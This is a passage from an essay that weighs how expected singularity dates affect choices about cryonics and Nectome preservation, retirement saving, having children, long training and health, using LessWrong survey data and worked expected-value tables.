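A more common fear is waking up as a whole brain emulation, a copy of one's brain running as software, and being forced to work as a slave. niplav thinks this is unlikely for economic reasons. If emulation is common, copies of the most capable people will provide plenty of cheap labour, and a damaged brain from 2026 would be hard to scan and not worth much. If emulation is rare, the few people able to do it are unlikely to look for brains in a cryonics warehouse, unless the law protects the living but not the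 frozen.

A hostile superintelligence would also threaten living people, whose intact brains are easier to use than frozen ones. Unlike people in cryonic storage, though, the living might see the danger coming and be able to end their lives. Defenders of cryonics doubt that this option is worth much, because an AI that wanted people's minds would have no reason to warn them.

Even so, a very small chance of a terrible outcome can outweigh a larger chance of a good one. In the table, someone who dies now and expects the Singularity in 2045 has a 5 per cent chance of a revival worth $2.5 million. A 0.1 per cent chance of a revival fifty times as bad as that one is good would cancel the whole benefit. Nobody can estimate the probability of such a bad revival to within a factor of ten, so people who give great weight to extreme suffering can consistently refuse cryonics whatever date they expect.

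Alcor lets members record how they would like to be revived, and promises to follow their wishes where it can. One member doubted that cryonics companies are competent enough to carry out an order to destroy a brain if the world got worse. A fast takeoff might give the companies only days to notice that it had.

### Nectome and the four futures

The quality of preservation could matter more than the date. Standard cryonics replaces the water in the brain with a fluid that turns to glass instead of ice when cooled. The fluid has to travel through the blood vessels, which begin to close within minutes of the heart stopping. According to Harms, it can no longer reach most of the brain after about 15 minutes. He is 90 per cent confident that most patients wait more than a day between legal death and preservation, and gives a 15 per cent chance that the typical patient's brain gets enough fluid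 in the regions that matter most.

With an expected date of 2045, replacing the 0.6 in the calculation with 0.15 cuts the benefit for the person dying now from $124,000 to $31,000, well below the $80,000 price. This reduces the benefit more than moving the date from 2032 to 2080 does. Harms still thinks standard cryonics is clearly better than nothing and has kept his Alcor membership, partly because Alcor handles emergencies.

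Nectome, a company in Oregon, tries to solve the problem by starting preservation almost immediately after death. It pumps in aldehydes, chemicals that fix brain proteins in place, and then stores the body at about −30°C. The method won prizes for preserving the fine structure of a rabbit's brain and a pig's brain, but when Harms visited in March 2026, the company had not yet used it on a client. Because the procedure has to begin within about twelve minutes of a quick death, patients need to schedule their deaths with medical assistance, which Oregon allows only for people whom doctors expect to die within six months. The method is therefore an option for the person in the last rows of the table, but not for a 30-year-old who dies in a car crash.

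Nectome's full price is $250,000, but even perfect preservation would be worth only about $235,000 to someone dying now if the medicine and revival came in 2032 and the other figures in the table stayed the same. On those figures, Nectome's early price of $100,000, available until the end of April 2026, was a much better deal.

Harms was already an enthusiast, and bought two of Nectome's discount cards for $20,000 each. The company liked his essay and hired him to write more. In the first piece it paid for, he considers whether preservation still makes sense in the age of AI, and goes through four possible futures.

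In the first scenario, superintelligence arrives within a few years and cures disease and ageing. Harms accepts that some young people would then be fine without preservation. He argues for preserving people who might die just before the cure, such as his 90-year-old grandmother or a child with cancer. The calculation supports him here, since an early date gives the dying their best odds.

In the second, AI kills everyone. He concedes that Nectome would hardly matter then, because the preserved would be lost along with the living. But he argues that trying to protect loved ones is still beautiful, and that the hope of a long life makes people more patient. Widespread preservation might also calm people who want to build AI as fast as possible because they see it as their only escape from death. He thinks an indifferent AI might keep frozen humans to trade with aliens, but he puts little hope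 in such stories. Apart from that last idea, none of these benefits depends on revival, so a buyer has to value them for their own sake.

In the third future, AI progress slows, either because it hits technical limits or because governments hold it back. Most people alive today would then die before the medicine arrived, so the ordinary arguments for cryonics would apply. Harms finds cryonics easiest to defend in this future. He is right about the young, but a patient dying today would spend decades longer in storage.

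He thinks the fourth future, a messy mixture of the other three, is the most realistic. There might be wars, failed AI takeovers and broken supply chains. Nectome's storage could then have an advantage, because it can use ordinary industrial freezers and a body treated with aldehydes should survive a period at room temperature, whereas Alcor needs regular deliveries of liquid nitrogen. Nectome also says it will cremate patients on request if the world becomes too dangerous. If its storage lost 0.5 per cent of patients a year instead of 1 per cent, someone preserved in 2026 would have a 76 per cent chance of still being in storage in 2080, compared with 58 per cent. By 2032 the difference would be only three percentage points.

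The essay recommends preservation in all four futures, which is unsurprising because the seller commissioned it. Harms admits that money would be better spent on reducing the risk from AI if it could do so noticeably, but he thinks few people have such an opportunity. He doesn't estimate how likely each future is or how much preservation is worth in each, and a buyer would need both estimates to decide whether the price is fair.

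One of Nectome's arguments does follow from an early date. In the comments on Harms's first essay, someone from the company suggested that technology workers who think the singularity is near should buy a transferable preservation, in case a relative becomes terminally ill in the next few years. A healthy 75-year-old has about a one in four chance of dying before 2032, roughly fifty times the risk of a 30-year-old, so the preservation is worth far more to a parent than to the worker who pays for it. The discount card suits this purpose less well than it appears to, because it takes 10 per cent off the price at once and a further 9 per cent each year. It reaches its full value only in 2036, four years after such a buyer might expect the singularity.

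## What people do about cryonics, savings, children and health

Between 2011 and 2024, the median date that LessWrong survey respondents gave for the singularity moved from 2080 to 2040. The earlier date is a reason for a healthy 30-year-old to spend less on cryonics, because life-extending medicine is more likely to arrive before they die. The typical respondent is about 30, yet the share who have signed up for cryonics has stayed about the same.

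### Cryonics sign-ups

| Survey | Signed up | Share of those who answered | Median chance that cryonics works | Median date for the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 2.9% | 10% | 2043 |
| 2023 | 24 | 4.6% | 10% | 2040 |
| 2024 | 13 | 5.0% | 10% | 2040 |

The first row comes from *2022 Survey Results*. In a survey held in about 2011, 795 people gave both their cryonics status and a probability that it works, and 36 of them (4.5 per cent) had signed up. The rate was lower in the much larger 2016 survey, where the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* counted 47 sign-ups among 2,565 respondents (1.8 per cent), though some of them probably skipped the question. That was still about 50,000 times the rate in the world's population.

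These figures can't show whether earlier dates changed anyone's mind. With 13 sign-ups among 262 answers, the true rate in 2024 could be from about 3 to 8 per cent. Different people answered each time, and the later surveys drew more heavily on committed members, who are the most likely to have signed up, which could hide a decline among ordinary readers. The surveys also count everyone currently signed up, not just recent joiners, so someone who signed up in 2010 and kept paying still counts in 2024, whatever they now expect.

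The estimated chance of success has been even steadier. The median was 10 per cent for 2009 to 2014 combined, and 10 per cent in each of the last three surveys. If respondents had worked out this estimate from their dates, it should have risen. At a 1 per cent annual risk of losing a patient, someone preserved in 2011 had a 50 per cent chance of still being in storage in 2080, while someone preserved in 2024 has an 85 per cent chance of still being in storage in 2040. That difference alone would raise an estimate of 10 per cent to 17 per cent. Most people probably just give a round number to mean "unlikely but possible".

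Growing fear of AI wouldn't show up in these answers, because respondents estimate the chance of revival "conditional on no global catastrophe destroying civilization before then", according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey*. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can still answer 10 per cent and refuse to sign up.

Respondents became more hopeful about medicine between 2011 and 2024. The average probability they gave that someone now living would reach the age of 1,000 rose from 24 to 37 per cent. The average probability they gave cryonics was 22 per cent in 2024, almost the same as in the early surveys. Beliefs should change in roughly this way if people expect to live until the medicine arrives, but the samples differ too much to prove that anyone reasoned like this.

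Many people who want cryonics haven't arranged it. In 2024, 51 respondents said they would like to sign up but hadn't got around to it, four times as many as had signed up. Another 15 said it wasn't available where they lived. Moving the expected date of the Singularity by ten or twenty years would have little effect on someone who has put off the paperwork for years.

### Belief and signing up

Scott Alexander, who ran the early surveys, found in both 2012 and 2013 that long-standing members were less confident than newcomers that cryonics would work, but far more likely to have signed up for it.

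| 2013 survey | Newcomers | Long-standing members |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance that cryonics works | 21% | 15% |
| Signed up | 0% | 13% |
| Rejected the idea of signing up | 48% | 25% |

Alexander thought that time on LessWrong might teach people to take a bet with poor odds if the prize is large enough. Another member, Mitchell Porter, objected that averages can mislead when a group contains two kinds of people. Among long-standing members, he found that those who had signed up for cryonics gave it an average 26 per cent chance of working, while those who hadn't gave it 12 per cent.

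Gwern's *LessWrong and cryonics* tested Alexander's pattern on individuals by combining the surveys from 2009 to 2014. Of the 3,920 responses, 64 per cent included all three necessary answers: cryonics status, chance of success and karma (the score a member earns from other people's votes). Members with more karma were slightly closer to signing up (a correlation of 0.06) and slightly less confident of success (−0.04), so the pattern was present but tiny. The correlation between confidence and willingness to sign up was 0.27, so confidence explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in willingness.

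Age could partly explain why long-standing LessWrong members are more doubtful about cryonics but more often signed up for it, even if they learned nothing about odds from the forum. In the 2014 survey, respondents over 26 gave cryonics a median chance of 7 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for those under 26. Older people have usually been on the forum longer and have more money for the fees.

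In the survey from about 2011, people still considering cryonics gave it an average chance of 27 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those who had already signed up. By 2016, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation, people who had signed up or were considering it were again more confident. The surveys' results have little in common except that a person's estimate is a poor guide to whether they will sign up.

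### Kim Suozzi and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Kim Suozzi was 23 and had brain cancer when she began raising money for her cryonic preservation. She told the economist James Miller that without cryonics her chance of survival was basically zero, even though she was in a trial of an experimental treatment. Cryonics interested her in large part because she found Kurzweil's forecasts plausible. Miller argued that if the singularity comes in 2045, a patient won't have to wait very long for revival. Soon after the interview, Alcor agreed to pay for her preservation. She died in January 2013.

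Members of LessWrong, including the researcher who expected human-level AI around 2083, answered Miller by pointing to Kurzweil's mixed record. At a 1 per cent annual risk, someone in Suozzi's position would have a 72 per cent chance of staying in storage from 2012 to 2045, and a 49 per cent chance of staying until 2083. The later date lowers the chance by about a third, which is a poor reason to refuse cryonics when somebody else is paying and the alternative is certain death. The quality of the preservation may have mattered more, since a later scan showed that the protective fluid had reached only the outer part of Suozzi's brain.

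Yudkowsky urged everyone to sign up for cryonics. In *You Only Live Twice* (2008), he told readers who had already decided to sign up to do it "RIGHT NOW", and suspected that more people had died while putting it off than cryonics organisations had ever preserved. He was paying $120 a year for membership of the Cryonics Institute, the cheaper of the main organisations, and $180 for life insurance that would cover the cost of preservation several times over. He made his remark about "lousy" parents in 2010.

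Randall linked Yudkowsky's later near silence on cryonics to his rising P(doom), which is plausible given Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. He argued there that freezing a brain probably doesn't erase the person, and that signing up means having "at least a little hope in the future". Neither point depends on when the singularity arrives. But by 2022 he was writing that humanity was very unlikely to survive AI, and without that hope little of his argument remains. He may also have gone quiet because he had already made his case, or because he thought warning people about AI was a better use of his time.

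The forum as a whole is still interested in cryonics. In March 2026 members published several new posts that linked to his essay, including an invitation to a sign-up party and a calculator for deciding whether to join. One of them received 555 points, more than four times the score of any older post that links to the essay. Some of the attention came from Nectome's sale, so it may not last.

### Saving for retirement

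An early singularity could affect savings in three ways, and each calls for different behaviour.

- Money becomes worthless to the saver because everyone is dead, or because a new regime ignores old property. The best plan would have been to spend it.
- Money becomes unnecessary because machines provide plenty for everyone. Saving would have done no harm except for the pleasures the saver gave up.
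- Money becomes unusually valuable because machines do most of the work and income goes to whoever owns them. A person who could no longer earn wages would badly need savings, preferably in shares or other assets that gain from growth. At a return of 20 per cent a year, they would multiply sixfold in ten years.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't put money into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave the magazine a similar reason, saying he expects machines to do everything by the time he could use the money, if people are still alive. In January 2026 Elon Musk told a podcast audience not to worry about saving for retirement in ten or twenty years, because it wouldn't matter. Soares expects catastrophe and Musk expects abundance,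 so they reach the same conclusion about saving from nearly opposite forecasts. Musk is also among the richest people in the world, so he wouldn't need retirement savings if his forecast were wrong.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and takes the risk of extinction seriously, gave the opposite advice in 2023. He told worried readers to keep saving for most of the usual reasons, but to think of it as building assets, which are useful long before retirement.

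The arithmetic mostly supports him. Suppose a 35-year-old can earn 5 per cent a year after inflation and plans to retire in thirty years. Any chance that the money will be useless by then acts like a lower rate of return:

| Chance that savings are useless by retirement | Equivalent cut in the annual return |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 90% | 7.7 percentage points |

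If the savings have a 50 per cent chance of turning out useless, the saver still comes out ahead on average. The expected return becomes negative only when that chance exceeds 77 per cent.

An early median date doesn't imply a figure that high. Someone who adopted the 2024 LessWrong quartiles would put the chance of a singularity by 2056, when this saver retires, at somewhat less than 75 per cent. If they also thought money had a one in three chance of keeping its value after a singularity, the chance that their savings would be useless is about 50 per cent. Soares presumably puts it much higher. His choice is consistent with his view of the danger, but it is a poor model for someone who merely expects the singularity in 2040.

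Where people keep their savings may matter more than how much they save. In an early LessWrong discussion, one member tried to design a single portfolio for retirement, cryonics and the singularity. It had to work if the economy stayed ordinary and he died at about 70, if he died young, if inflation destroyed the value of money, and if a technological boom rewarded people who could invest quickly. He wanted life insurance in case he died young and easily accessible money in case of a boom. A pension that locks money away until age 60 is a poor way to prepare for a boom in 2035, but tax relief and employer contributions can still make it worthwhile.

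His worry about inflation also applies to cryonics, because a life insurance policy usually pays a fixed sum. If prices rise by 4 per cent a year, a preservation that costs $80,000 today will cost about $213,000 in 25 years. Someone who expects to need the policy in 2030 can ignore this, but a buyer insuring against a late singularity would need to start with much more cover than today's price.

### Having children

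About a third of LessWrong survey respondents plan to have children or more children (32.6 per cent in 2022, 34.5 in 2023 and 33.5 in 2024). In 2024, the median respondent gave a 30 per cent chance that a catastrophe would kill more than nine-tenths of humanity before 2100. Yet 91 respondents that year planned to have more children, seven times as many as had signed up for cryonics. The median Singularity date had already moved close by 2022, so these surveys can't show whether plans for children changed when it did.

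A child born in 2026 would be six in 2032, 14 in 2040 and 54 in 2080. Whether the two earlier dates are a reason not to have the child depends on how a parent expects the singularity to go. If it goes well, the child will grow up with better medicine than any earlier generation had. If it kills everyone, the child will have had a short life, and parents disagree about whether a short happy life is worth starting. Parents who think it is can have children at almost any P(doom), but those who think an early death outweighs a happy childhood might refuse at a fairly low one, and a more exact date wouldn't change their minds.

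The date matters more to people who want to wait and see before having children. A woman of 32 who waits until 2032 to learn whether the early forecasts were right will be 38, when conceiving is noticeably harder. If she waits until the median date of 2040, she will be 46 and will probably have lost the chance to have a child without donated or frozen eggs. A couple who delay having children because they expect a catastrophe can't recover those years if it doesn't come, whereas someone who skipped retirement saving can save more later.

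In 2023, Mowshowitz advised people to go ahead and have children, and several people who predict a very early singularity have done so. Altman became a father in February 2025, four months before he wrote that the takeoff had started. Musk has more than a dozen children.

### Long training

Altman has said that his child, who would reach college age in the 2040s, will probably not go to college. Some students have already left college because of AI. Alice Blair, who started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, told Forbes she was afraid that, because of human-level AI, she might not live to graduate. She went to work for the Center for AI Safety.

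The date matters more for training than for saving, because a student pays up front and benefits over decades. Suppose a five-year course costs $60,000 a year in fees and lost wages, then raises the student's income by $40,000 a year. A student who starts in autumn 2026 would recover the $300,000 total in early 2039, after seven and a half years of work. They would lose most of that money if AI took over the profession in 2032, but would be more than $800,000 ahead if that happened in 2060.

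Whether to leave a course depends heavily on how much of it remains. In the United States, an 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor needs at least 11 years of university and hospital training, so someone who starts now will qualify in 2037 at the earliest. A student with one year left on a degree gives up only that year by staying and starts to benefit almost at once, so leaving makes sense only for someone who expects very rapid change or has an unusually good offer. Blair also had a motive that most students don't share. If AI is dangerous and close, a year of safety work now could be worth more than several later, even if her degree would have kept its full value.

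The largest change in the LessWrong surveys is in respondents' work. The share working in AI grew about sixfold between 2013 and 2022 and was still 15 per cent in 2024. Some of them surely changed careers because of when they expected the singularity, while others were already in the field and found the forum through their work.

### Living long enough

Kurzweil has given the same health advice for more than twenty years. In a 2004 book with the doctor Terry Grossman, he described three "bridges" to a very long life. The first is making the best use of existing medical knowledge, which should keep people alive until biotechnology can slow ageing. The second is biotechnology, which should keep them alive until the third, tiny machines that can repair the body from inside. Kurzweil at one time took about 250 supplement pills a day, and he has also signed up for cryonics in case the first bridge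 doesn't keep him alive long enough.

How much an early date strengthens this advice depends on age. Suppose that good habits cut a person's risk of death by a fifth in every year. On the mortality figures used above for cryonics, their chance of living to see the medicine rises by these amounts:

| Person in 2026 | Medicine in 2032 | Medicine in 2045 | Medicine in 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, aged 30 | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 points | 8 points |
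| Healthy, aged 75 | 5 points | 6 points | Almost nothing |

A 75-year-old has no realistic hope of living to see a late singularity, but good habits could keep them alive until an early one. A 30-year-old will almost certainly live to see 2032 or 2045, so health matters most to them if the singularity is late. Accidents account for more than half of a 30-year-old's risk of dying this year, and wearing a seat belt will probably do more than any supplement to help them reach an early singularity.

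Exercise, sleep and not smoking are good for people even if no singularity ever comes. Unproven treatments may turn out to be harmful. Beta-carotene pills looked promising until large trials in the 1990s found more lung cancer among smokers who took them. A healthy person who expects an early singularity has less reason to take that kind of risk, because they only have to stay alive until researchers have tested something better. Someone who is already dying can't wait, so an experimental drug may be worth the risk.

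### Comparing the two mistakes

Each of these choices can go wrong in two ways. A person can prepare for a long ordinary future that never comes, or skip the preparation and then need it. Let E be the loss from preparing if the early date is right, and L the loss from not preparing if it is wrong. Skipping the preparation is the better choice only if the probability of the early date is above

L / (E + L)

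The figures used so far give these thresholds, if a dollar is worth the same to the person at every age:

| Choice | E | L | Skip it only above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving $1,000 at 35 for retirement at 65 | $1,000 | $3,300 | 77% |
| Five years of training, then 35 years of work | $300,000 | $1.1 million | 79% |
| Cryonics from age 30 (medicine in 2032 or 2080) | $3,000 | $7,000 | 70% |

In the first two rows, skipping the preparation makes sense only if the singularity arrives early and also makes the savings or the training worthless. The exact thresholds depend on invented costs, but in all three rows the chance of the early date must be far above 50% to justify skipping the preparation.

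The case for preparing now is weaker when people can change course later. The 30-year-old can put off cryonics until 2032 at little risk, so waiting costs much less than the $7,000 in the table. A student who takes a year's leave can usually go back. But when waiting would rule out a choice, as it often does with having children, people who want the ordinary future have to act before they know which date was right.
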